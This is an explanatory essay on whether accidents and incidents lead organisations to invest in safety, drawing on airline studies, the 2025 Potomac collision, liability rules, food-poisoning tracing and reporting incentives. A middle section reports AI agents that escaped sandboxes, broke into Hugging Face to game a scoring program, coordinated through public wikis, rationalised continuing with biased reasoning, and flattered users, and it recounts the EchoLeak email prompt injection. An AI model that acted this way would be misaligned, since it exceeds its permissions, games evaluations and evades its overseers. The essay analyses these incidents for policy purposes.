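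Bennett and Snyder's article won *Strategy Science*'s best paper award in 2026, nine years after the journal published it. The judges, quoted in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), thought the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature. Bennett and Snyder are more careful, saying that other variables in the earlier studies may have reduced the problem. They did not repeat those studies.

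The satellite study's results are the most likely to be distorted, because it used the flawed combination of counts. The airline study's results should be less distorted, because it counted events over three years instead of the airline's whole history. Its modest result for an airline's own accidents is probably more reliable than the stronger results from launches.

### Bad luck and better reporting

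A company's accidents can also fall after a bad year by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose 100 identical airlines average two accidents a year each and never change anything. In a typical year, about 14 of them will have four or more accidents, with an average of 4.5. The next year, those 14 will average about two again. A researcher who followed only those 14 would see their accidents fall by more than half, even though the airlines had learned nothing.

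Comparing each airline with its own average over many years reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If an airline had ten accidents in five years and six of them came in one year, the other four years must average one, so the bad year will look like an exception that the airline corrected. The distortion shrinks as the record gets longer.

Changes in reporting can hide a safety improvement or make one appear where there was none. Suppose an airline has 100 incidents a year and staff report half of them. After a crash the airline takes more care, so incidents fall to 75, but staff now report 80% of them. Reported incidents rise from 50 to 60 even though the airline has become safer. If the crash instead made staff afraid to report, reported incidents could fall without any improvement in safety.

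Haunschild and Sullivan had to deal with a real change of this kind. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, introduced a computerised surveillance system that greatly increased the number of reported incidents. Accidents are much harder to conceal, so the researchers also analysed them separately. Airlines with more past accidents still had fewer later ones, so changes in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole result.

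### Other airlines' accidents

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after other companies' accidents as well as their own. Regression to the mean is less of a concern for the improvement after other companies' accidents, because one airline's bad luck doesn't make another's next year look better.

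But a crash can also lead the FAA to impose a new rule on the whole industry, which would make every airline safer whether or not its managers chose to learn from the accident. In that case, the pressure channel would explain much of the improvement.

Haunschild and Sullivan also conclude that airlines with many types of aircraft learn from the experience of others. Their evidence for this is weaker, since they measured industry experience by the total distance all airlines had flown. That total rises every year as technology and regulation advance, and it doesn't measure accidents.

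Companies sometimes ignore a warning from another company. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

### Near misses that airlines ignore

Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses in a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

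The near misses that didn't lead to improvement included a crew member becoming incapacitated, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, and false alarms, according to The Enterprise. Madsen told The Daily Universe (2016), a student newspaper, that airlines are still more attentive to near misses than any other industry.

The result doesn't prove that airlines spend too little on these events. If false alarms hardly ever lead to crashes, an airline would be right to spend nothing on them. The study also measures learning by later accidents, so it could miss an airline that responded properly to a problem that rarely causes accidents.

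In other cases, a history without accidents was clearly misleading. On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had approached steeply and fast, which had worked on earlier flights. Each safe landing would have made this kind of approach seem more normal.

Even precise counts of near misses can be hard to interpret. Researchers used one month of surveillance data from four airports to count how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times at Atlanta and 6 times at Minneapolis-St. Paul, with no collisions at either. The Georgetown article says these cases were 31% more frequent at Atlanta. But its own counts of how often aircraft came near each other give Atlanta a lower rate, 8.3 cases per 100,000 encounters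 compared with 9.3 at Minneapolis-St. Paul. The 31% figure is presumably based on another measure of exposure. Memphis had only 5 cases but the highest rate of the four airports, about 30 per 100,000.

### The record over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA), killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

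The Black Hawk helicopter was flying along Route 4, a corridor with a height limit of 200 feet that passed under the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB warned in March 2025 that a helicopter at that limit could be only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Black Hawk was above the limit, and investigators found that a faulty instrument had probably led its pilots to think they were 100 feet lower than they were.

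There had been many earlier warnings. Michigan Public (2025) gives the board's figures for October 2021 to December 2024.

| | Number | Per 100,000 commercial flights |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial take-offs and landings | 944,179 | |
| Helicopter and airliner close to each other | 15,214 | 1,611 |
| Helicopter and airliner very close | 85 | 9 |

According to FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*, aircraft are "close" when they are less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and "very close" when they are less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. There were about 13 close events a day and about two very close events a month.

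An alerting system recorded at least one close call a month from 2011 to 2024, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Calls for Ban on Certain Helicopter Traffic Near DC's Reagan Airport* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the helicopter may have been too high in more than half of these cases and that two-thirds happened at night. The January 2025 collision also happened at night, and the helicopter may also have been too high.

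In KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says that the FAA had already collected the reports of more than 80 serious close calls but that her agency was the first to draw attention to them. The final report lists five programmes for reporting such events and three sources of automatic position data. In February 2026, Homendy was still urging the FAA to adopt a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. Without one, it would be hard to combine those sources into a single count.

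The organisation that designed the route had records of the incidents, but others who could have acted, or pressed it to change, had little access to them. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and was unaware of some of the risks near the airport. The board also found that limited access to data about close approaches made it harder for the industry and other parts of government to identify the danger.

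The FAA's leaders may not have understood the data they had, but they had other warnings. Controllers at the airport had repeatedly complained that the route left too little space between helicopters and jets. Homendy said that managers had rejected their concerns for years. Employees told investigators that managers had discouraged some reports because the reports made the control tower "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. The FAA was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but it produced no evidence that it had done so recently.

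The investigators thought that controllers had probably become desensitised to near misses, which is plausible given an average of 13 close approaches a day. Such desensitisation would also suggest a limit to the finding that people learn from near misses when the danger is obvious. Controllers knew that aircraft could collide, but they had seen thousands of close approaches end safely.

The safe outcomes were weaker evidence than they probably seemed. By the earlier formula for a record with no incidents, 14 years without a collision rule out only rates above about one collision every five years, with 95% confidence, and few people would accept a rate that high at a major airport.

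As at Texas City, though, the warnings are easier to pick out afterwards. Investigators knew which airport and which route to examine, while the FAA had data from the whole country. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the hazards behind major disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. But a review of disasters leaves out similar warnings that no disaster followed, including those that people acted on in time. A fair test would compare Washington with other airports that had similar numbers of close calls. Homendy has said that there are other hot spots and that she doubts the FAA is paying attention to them.

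Within weeks of the collision, officials announced new restrictions on helicopter routes around Washington, according to WTOP's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). They could have made the same changes years earlier using the data on close calls that the FAA already had, but it took the deaths to draw public attention to the route.

### How long do the lessons last?

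A company that learns from an accident may later forget. To test this, Haunschild and Sullivan tried different ways of counting an airline's past events. Their model worked best when it used only the last three years and gave an event from last year three times as much weight as one from three years ago. This suggests that the effect of an accident fades within a few years. The estimate is rough, because the researchers chose among a few simple patterns, and most of their main results were similar whichever they used.

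In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) describe drug makers as alternating between the two. A serious error can prompt a company to learn, but the company may forget the lesson over time. If so, a study of the first year after an error could find a large improvement, while a study of the fifth year could find none.

The fading of extra care after an accident matters most when disasters are rare. If a company has a disaster every 20 years and is more careful for three years after each one, it will be back to its usual level of care 85% of the time. A company with frequent small incidents would have more reminders, provided that people notice them.

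It is too early to say whether the lesson is being forgotten in Washington. In September 2026, the safety board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). One disagreement concerned equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. Two months later, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) described a report that called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle.

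The FAA may never have accepted some of the board's advice, rather than accepting it and later forgetting it. According to Homendy, the board had made some of the same recommendations after similar collisions over several decades, and others had rejected or ignored them. Even repeated accidents don't guarantee that anyone will pay for the recommended changes.

### Fewer accidents are not the same as more spending

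The main weakness of this research as evidence that incidents drive safety investment is that it rarely measures investment. Bennett and Snyder list four typical studies, none of which uses spending as its outcome. The railway study measures accident costs, the satellite study failed launches, the heart surgeon study the results of operations, and the airline study accidents and incidents per departure.

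A company can become safer without spending much, for example by changing a procedure. It can also spend more without having fewer accidents. In the earlier formula for safety effort, a company that faces more danger increases its spending just enough to keep its incident rate the same, so a study of accident rates would not reveal the increase.

Data breaches could provide a more direct test, because many companies have a separate budget for computer security and a breach often has a known date. Researchers could compare security budgets over several years at companies that had a breach and similar companies that didn't. They would need to exclude lawyers' fees and compensation for customers, which don't prevent another breach. Pressure from investors might be weak, since share prices fell little after the disclosed cyberattacks that Amir, Levi and Livne studied.

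Total spending can also be a misleading measure of safety improvement. After the Washington collision, the government promised to overhaul the national air traffic control system, which FedScoop says could cost more than $30 billion. The system was already ageing, so much of it might have been replaced anyway. The board mainly criticised the position of the helicopter route and the failure to review it, and new equipment alone wouldn't have corrected either. Moving helicopters away from the runway dealt with the danger much more directly and probably cost far less, but a researcher who measured only budgets would give that change almost no weight.

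## What happens when the cause or the culprit is unclear?

After the collision over the Potomac, everyone knew whose aircraft had collided, and investigators could trace the crash to a badly placed route and, probably, a faulty instrument. With AI incidents, people often don't know whose system acted, or they know whose it was but not why it acted. The cause could be the model, the test environment, a contractor's mistake or a user's instructions.

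Uncertainty about the culprit and uncertainty about the cause mostly weaken different reasons to spend on safety. A victim who doesn't know whose agent broke in can't sue the developer or stop buying from it, so the developer faces less pressure. The developer may still know that the agent was its own and learn from the incident. If everyone knows whose agent it was but nobody knows why it broke in, the developer can be sued without knowing which repair would prevent a repeat, so it learns less from the incident.

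The separation isn't complete. OpenAI couldn't learn from the Hugging Face breach until it realised the intruders were its own agents. A developer that can blame a contractor will probably face less pressure.

In their table of agent incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence about who acted separately from confidence about why. Confidence about who acted is high in 13 of the 16 entries, but confidence about why is high in only one, a set of academic experiments on pricing. The figure of 13 probably makes it look easier to identify who acted than it is, because most of the cases come from developers' own disclosures, and a developer rarely discloses an incident that nobody has connected to it.

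### Who pays when several could be responsible?

Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, considers harm that has several possible causes, such as a lung cancer that could have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. Civil courts commonly use a threshold under which a defendant that more likely than not caused the harm pays for all of it, and any other defendant pays nothing.

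Holding a company liable only when it probably caused the harm can lead it to take too little care or too much. If its probability of having caused the harm is always below 50%, it never pays, so liability gives it no reason to take care. If the probability is always above 50%, it also pays for harm that others caused. The alternative is to make each company pay in proportion to its probability of having caused the harm. On average, each then pays for exactly the harm it causes, which gives it the right incentive.

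Suppose there are four AI developers, and each developer's agents would cause 4 break-ins a year without any safety effort. Each break-in costs the victim $10m, and nobody can tell whose agent caused it. Safety effort costs $1m a unit and works as well as in the baseline example (k = 0.5). Liability is the developers' only reason to spend on safety.

| Rule | Units of effort per developer | Break-ins a year, all four developers |
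|---|---|---|
| A developer pays only if it is more likely than not responsible | 0 | 16 |
| Each developer pays a fixed quarter of every loss | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Each developer pays in proportion to its actual probability | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Under the threshold, each developer has a 25% chance of being responsible, so none ever pays. The last rule produces the same effort as perfect tracing would.

Charging each of the four developers a fixed quarter works much less well than charging them according to the actual probabilities. With a fixed quarter, a developer that prevents one of its own break-ins saves only $2.5m, and its three rivals save the rest. If payments follow the actual probabilities, a careful developer's share of the blame falls along with its break-ins, so it keeps the whole $10m saving. But a court would then have to estimate how dangerous each developer's agents still are, which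 is hard when nobody can trace the break-ins.

Under the threshold, a developer that causes more incidents than its rival can pay too much. If its agents caused six of every ten break-ins and the rival's caused four, it would pay for all ten.

Stremitzer and Tabbach question whether real courts decide cases the way such models assume. Courts often award full damages against a careless defendant when they can't rule out that its carelessness caused the harm. If so, doubt about the cause may reduce pressure less than doubt about the culprit does.

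### Tracing food poisoning to its producer

Food poisoning is the best natural test of what happens when culprits become easier to identify. In 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected more than 700 people with E. coli, and four died. Health officials took 39 days to establish that the cases had a common source (Krisberg 2016).

PulseNet, a network of American public health laboratories, began in 1996 with ten laboratories testing for one kind of bacteria. Five years later it included 46 state laboratories (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, *PulseNet*, 2001). The laboratories record a DNA fingerprint of the bacteria from each patient's sample. If patients in Ohio and Arizona have the same unusual strain, they may have eaten the same contaminated food, and investigators can look for what their meals had in common.

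States joined PulseNet at different times and contributed different amounts of data. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) used these differences to estimate how participation affected reported illnesses between 1994 and 2009. It separately estimated how many illnesses faster recalls prevented. Healio's *CDC's PulseNet significantly reduces incidence, impact of foodborne illness* (2016) reports that the recall estimate drew on 15 recalls of ground beef and on recalls linked to five large salmonella outbreaks.

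| Bacteria | Illnesses avoided a year, from the comparison of states | Illnesses avoided through faster recalls (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 266,522 | 16,994 (3,750 to 33,021) |
| E. coli | 9,489 | 2,819 (2,480 to 6,943) |
| Listeria | 56 | No estimate |

Scharff and colleagues value the first set of benefits at $507m a year and the second at $37m. The network costs public health agencies $7.3m a year.

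The state comparison is more relevant to safety investment, because a recall only limits an outbreak that has already begun. In a passage Krisberg quotes, the researchers argue that companies change their processes in response to better detection, which gives them useful information and also exposes them to lawsuits and damaged reputations. The researchers don't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the legal and reputational pressure.

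The researchers didn't observe the companies' spending either, but inferred that companies had invested more because fewer people fell ill. Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet* acknowledges that some of the benefit may have come from better-informed governments and consumers. Scharff thought that changes by companies probably explained most of it, but his team couldn't estimate what those changes had cost.

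I also think comparing states could bias the estimate in either direction. Large food producers sell across the country, so a cleaner factory should also protect people in states that contribute little to PulseNet. The estimate would leave out that benefit and be too low. But any differences between states must then come from something more local, such as smaller producers or better health departments. If good health departments both contributed more data and prevented illness in other ways, the estimate would be too high.

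The estimates are uncertain. Krisberg gives a range of $14m to $647m for the savings from better industry practices. The federal agency that coordinates PulseNet funded the study and employed several of the researchers. But better surveillance should lead officials to record more illnesses, so a fall in recorded illness is more convincing than a fall in most incident counts.

In *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021) include this effect in their model of whole genome sequencing, a more precise successor to DNA fingerprinting. Using outbreaks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated between 1999 and 2019, they found that every additional 1,000 genomes in the database came with about six fewer recorded illnesses a year for each type of bacteria.

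Brown and colleagues work for or with the FDA, which helped create the programme. They assume in their model that tracing makes companies invest more in safety, so the result is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it. They tried to account for new food safety rules that took effect in the same years, but this is hard to do fully because tracing can itself lead to new rules. CDC credits PulseNet's investigations with both new regulations and lasting changes in industry practices.

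### Diseases that appear decades later

Workplace disease is often much harder to trace than the outbreaks PulseNet detects, because a long delay can hide the culprit, the cause or both. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears several decades after exposure. By then a worker may have had many employers, some of which no longer exist.

The cause of mesothelioma is rarely in doubt, but it is often unclear which employer was responsible. If three employers exposed a worker equally, each has about a one-in-three chance of being responsible, which is below the usual threshold, so the worker would lose against all of them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's highest court made an exception and let workers claim from any employer that had materially increased their risk. Four years later, the court limited each employer's payment to its share of the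 risk. Parliament quickly reversed that decision for mesothelioma, so a worker can again recover the full amount from a single employer. This protects workers whose other employers no longer exist, but it can make a surviving employer pay for more harm than it caused.

When a worker gets lung cancer, the employer may be known but the cause unclear. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 workers would get the disease anyway, and dust at a factory raises this to 18. The dust causes 8 of the 18 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 44%. A court that applies the threshold strictly would not make the factory pay for any of them.

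Delay weakens both channels even if everyone eventually agrees on what happened. An employer that looks only at its current staff may see healthy people for decades. At 5% interest, a payment of $10m in 30 years costs about $2.3m today. In the earlier formula, this discounting cuts effort from 6 units to 3.1. Managers who expect to have retired by then may ignore the payment altogether.

### Whose agents were they?

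AI agents have no equivalent of PulseNet, but the researchers who connected the German wiki posts to OpenAI used a similar method. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they began without a suspect and asked a language model which kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to change. Its suggestions included old wikis.

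About half of the usernames on the German wiki appeared to refer to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Researchers also found signs that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki afterwards. Anyone can choose a username or rent space on Azure, so each clue is weak alone but much stronger when combined with the others. OpenAI acknowledged the episode soon after the researchers published.

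Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that other people then looked elsewhere for matching usernames, identical strings of data and similar messages. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, identified 18 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a group of volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, though most of the finds were small and many lacked independent confirmation.

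On most of the new sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but couldn't tell which company was running the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point, so although the public could see that something had gone wrong on the other sites, it had no particular developer to blame.

Even detailed records may not identify the culprit. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe, yet it didn't know whose model was responsible when it announced the breach. Agents are also easiest to trace when they leave distinctive names and phrases. Few developers are likely to make their agents easy to recognise unless the law requires it, because they would attract liability that their rivals avoid.

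Identifying the culprit can be even harder when a private user runs the agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case in which an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent's operator was anonymous and came forward only later. Until then, the volunteer couldn't know whether to blame a person who had given the agent hostile instructions or a developer whose model had produced the attack without such instructions.

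Knowing which developer's agents were involved doesn't show which safeguard failed. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they thought the wiki posts and the Hugging Face breach involved separate groups of OpenAI's agents. The first group had permission to use the web, while the second had escaped from a restricted environment, so fixing the safeguard that failed in one case might not have prevented the other. The researchers could also see only part of what happened on the wiki, and they acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what exactly the agents had done (*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*).

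### A faulty test or a reckless model?

The four break-ins that Anthropic had reported by September 2026 all happened in exercises built by the same outside contractor. A configuration error had given the models the internet access that their instructions ruled out. In its July report, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Part of the evidence for this view was that the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

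In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased, and that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that justified continuing. Nobody had changed their mind about whose models had acted, but the new explanation called for different spending. Biased reasoning requires changes to training in addition to the better checks on contractors that a configuration error would require.

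When Anthropic tried to recreate the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for newer models. If the test conditions were the same, the difference must come from the models. The information given to a model matters too, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that an attack was unauthorised. And none of the models could have reached a real company if the connection had been closed. Correcting any of these faults would have prevented some or all of the harm, so asking which repair prevents the most harm for its cost is more useful than looking for a single true cause.

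The UK AI Security Institute's tests point to the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs (about 40 per 100 runs), while GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 (about 6 per 100). The comparison is rough because all 19 actions came from ten runs. The institute had also misconfigured some of the instructions, but it concluded that this didn't fully explain the behaviour because some agents with correct instructions behaved similarly.

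Incidents are harder to learn from when several developers share a contractor. Suppose the same faulty setting causes one incident at each of four developers. Each may dismiss its incident as a fluke, while the contractor can see a pattern. If confidentiality agreements stop the contractor from warning them, the developers will lack the evidence they need to decide how much to spend on safety. Developers also have an incentive to blame a configuration error even when they are partly at fault, because such an error sounds cheap to fix and suggests that their models are safe.

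The reasons for the Hugging Face breach are also disputed. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for answers so they could cheat. Outside investigators found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the program would also check their method. If Hugging Face is right, OpenAI should keep answers out of its agents' reach, whereas clearer information about the scoring might have helped more if OpenAI is right. Closing the route to the internet would have worked in either case, so a developer doesn't always need to resolve such a dispute before spending money on safety.

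### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the evidence that could distinguish between possible causes of an incident. The table summarises the main kinds of evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Training or a recent update | The exact model version, training records and a log of changes |
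| Unclear or conflicting instructions | The developer's standing instructions and the user's prompt |
| Misleading or malicious material | A copy of the web pages, emails and files the agent received |
| A faulty tool or excessive permissions | The tool's version, permissions, error messages and activity |
| A mistake by the agent | Its written reasoning, responses and actions |

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, so the company responsible was never in doubt. But public accounts don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or recognised them and complied anyway. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Microsoft's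 fix addressed the cause.

A developer with full access may not know the cause either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Without a record of every change, it would have struggled even to form that theory.

An investigator can test a theory by rerunning an incident with one thing changed, as Anthropic did. This requires the same model version and settings, so a developer may have to keep a model it no longer uses. A model's written reasoning is a useful source of theories, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

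The records must also be kept until someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The median delay between an event and its disclosure in Manifold's ledger is 70 days, and an investigation that began that late would come too late for records kept for only 30 days. Anthropic evidently keeps some internal test records for longer, since its review in July found break-ins from April.

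Longer storage has drawbacks besides its effect on customers' privacy. Steptoe points out that an opponent in an American lawsuit might be able to demand the notes agents leave for one another.

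## Do reporting rules raise safety spending or hide incidents?

A developer that expects its records to be used against it in court has a reason to keep fewer of them. Reporting rules can have a similar effect. If each reported incident costs a company money, the company can avoid that cost by preventing incidents or by not reporting them, and not reporting them is often cheaper.

### Two ways to avoid a fine

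Suppose investigators discover one in five of the incidents that a developer hides, and the developer pays $10m for each one discovered. Hiding an incident then costs $2m on average. A developer that cares only about money will report its incidents if the fine for a reported one is lower than $2m, and hide them if it is higher.

The table applies the earlier formula for safety effort with its baseline numbers, except that fines are now the developer's only loss.

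| Fine for a reported incident | Fine for a hidden incident that investigators discover | Units of effort | Incidents a year | Incidents the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $1m | $10m | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Just under $2m | $10m | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $5m | $10m | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $5m | $50m | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Raising the fine for reported incidents increases the developer's safety effort, but only up to $2m. Raising it from $2m to $5m doesn't increase effort further, because the developer hides its incidents instead of reporting them and still expects to lose $2m on each. A larger fine for hiding incidents restores reporting and increases safety effort. Investigators could achieve the same by discovering more than half of the hidden incidents.

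Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, recommend fining people who report their own violations slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. The reduced fine deters violations almost as well, and the authorities no longer have to investigate the people who come forward.

Reducing fines for self-reported incidents works only if the authorities control most of what a developer loses by reporting. An AI regulator can reduce its own fine, but it can't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing. If lost customers and lawsuits cost the developer $3m per reported incident, it will hide its incidents even if the regulator imposes no fine.

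### Companies that would rather not look

A developer can report only the incidents it has found, so it can also avoid fines by not searching. Suppose its logs contain ten incidents that it hasn't found. Reading the logs costs $1m and the fine for each reported incident is $1m, so searching and reporting what it finds costs $11m. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders will discover two of the ten. If a court fines it $3m for each of those, it pays $6m and saves $5m by not searching. A larger fine for hiding incidents wouldn't help, because the developer didn't know about these incidents and so wasn't hiding them.

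Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) show in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that fines can give companies the right incentives if the fines depend on how hard each company looked for violations. Regulators often can't observe that, so they consider three substitutes: how the regulator found the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it.

California's AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that never reads its logs can leave incidents unreported without missing the deadline.

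The US Environmental Protection Agency already reduces fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. In a 2004 follow-up, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those the agency found itself, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Companies that search carefully may have fewer serious violations, but companies may also disclose minor ones and hide serious ones. If an AI developer regularly disclosed minor incidents, it would be similarly unclear whether it was hiding serious ones.

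### Putting the record in front of people

Publicity is another kind of penalty, and there is fairly good evidence that it changes what companies do. Since 2010, American companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find those records on a government website, so the rule mainly changed who was likely to see them.

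*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have hidden some, but government inspectors write the citations, so concealment alone is unlikely to explain both declines.

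Labour productivity also fell, which suggests the mines were giving up output to work more safely. Few studies come this close to observing safety investment. But the timing complicates the result, because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. The mine's owner was a listed company, and other listed companies may have been reacting to that disaster as well as to the rule.

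Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases about employers that had broken workplace safety rules. From 2009, the workplace safety agency OSHA generally issued one when the fines from an inspection passed a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so Johnson could estimate the effect of a press release by comparing what happened around each. After a press release, injuries fell and inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

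These press releases were based on inspectors' findings, so an employer couldn't avoid one by leaving an accident out of its log. Publicity based on a company's own reports is riskier because it penalises the companies that report most. For AI, this is an argument for publishing outside evaluators' findings as well as developers' own incident counts.

Laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen depend on the companies' own reports. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different dates at which American states adopted such laws to estimate that adoption reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have invested in better security, but the reduction could also have happened without that investment if customers protected themselves after being warned, for example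 by cancelling cards.

### Premiums that rise with injuries

Reported injuries cost employers money through workers' compensation insurance. Insurers in many countries use experience rating, which raises an employer's premium when its recent claims exceed those of similar employers. An employer's own claims matter much more if it is large, because small employers' premiums depend mostly on their industry's record.

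There is some evidence that workers' compensation insurance prevents injuries. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that American workplace deaths would be up to a third more common without it. Deaths are hard to hide, so underreporting can't explain much of that effect. In a 2007 review, Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, but many of the studies measured injuries by counting claims, which employers can also reduce by discouraging workers from filing.

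Some employers discourage injury reports and claims. A 2020 study for British Columbia's compensation board estimated that employers had used pressure or inducements to suppress claims in roughly 4% to 13% of cases. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them to give an injury less treatment than it needed so that the employer wouldn't have to record it. The office mentioned compensation costs and the fear of losing contracts as possible motives.

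Experience rating thus seems to lead firms both to prevent incidents and to hide some of them. Pricing AI risk by a developer's reported incidents would probably have the same effects. Pricing by tests and inspections would avoid rewarding developers for not reporting incidents, although the insurer would have to pay for them.

### Reports without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

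The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. It soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what its analysts learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who reports within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

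The number of reports is good evidence that protection makes people willing to report, but much weaker evidence about safety. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a type of incident happens, and there doesn't seem to be a controlled estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented. The FAA's long failure to act on close calls near Washington shows that collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone pays to fix the hazard.

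American railways have tested a similar system since 2007. Workers report close calls confidentially, and a team from the union, the railway and the regulator looks for causes and recommends changes. *Derailments Decreased at a C3RS Site at Midterm*, an interim evaluation, reported fewer derailments at one participating site, and the final evaluation in 2019 was broadly favourable. But only a few railways took part, all of them volunteers, and a site that joined after a bad year might have improved anyway.

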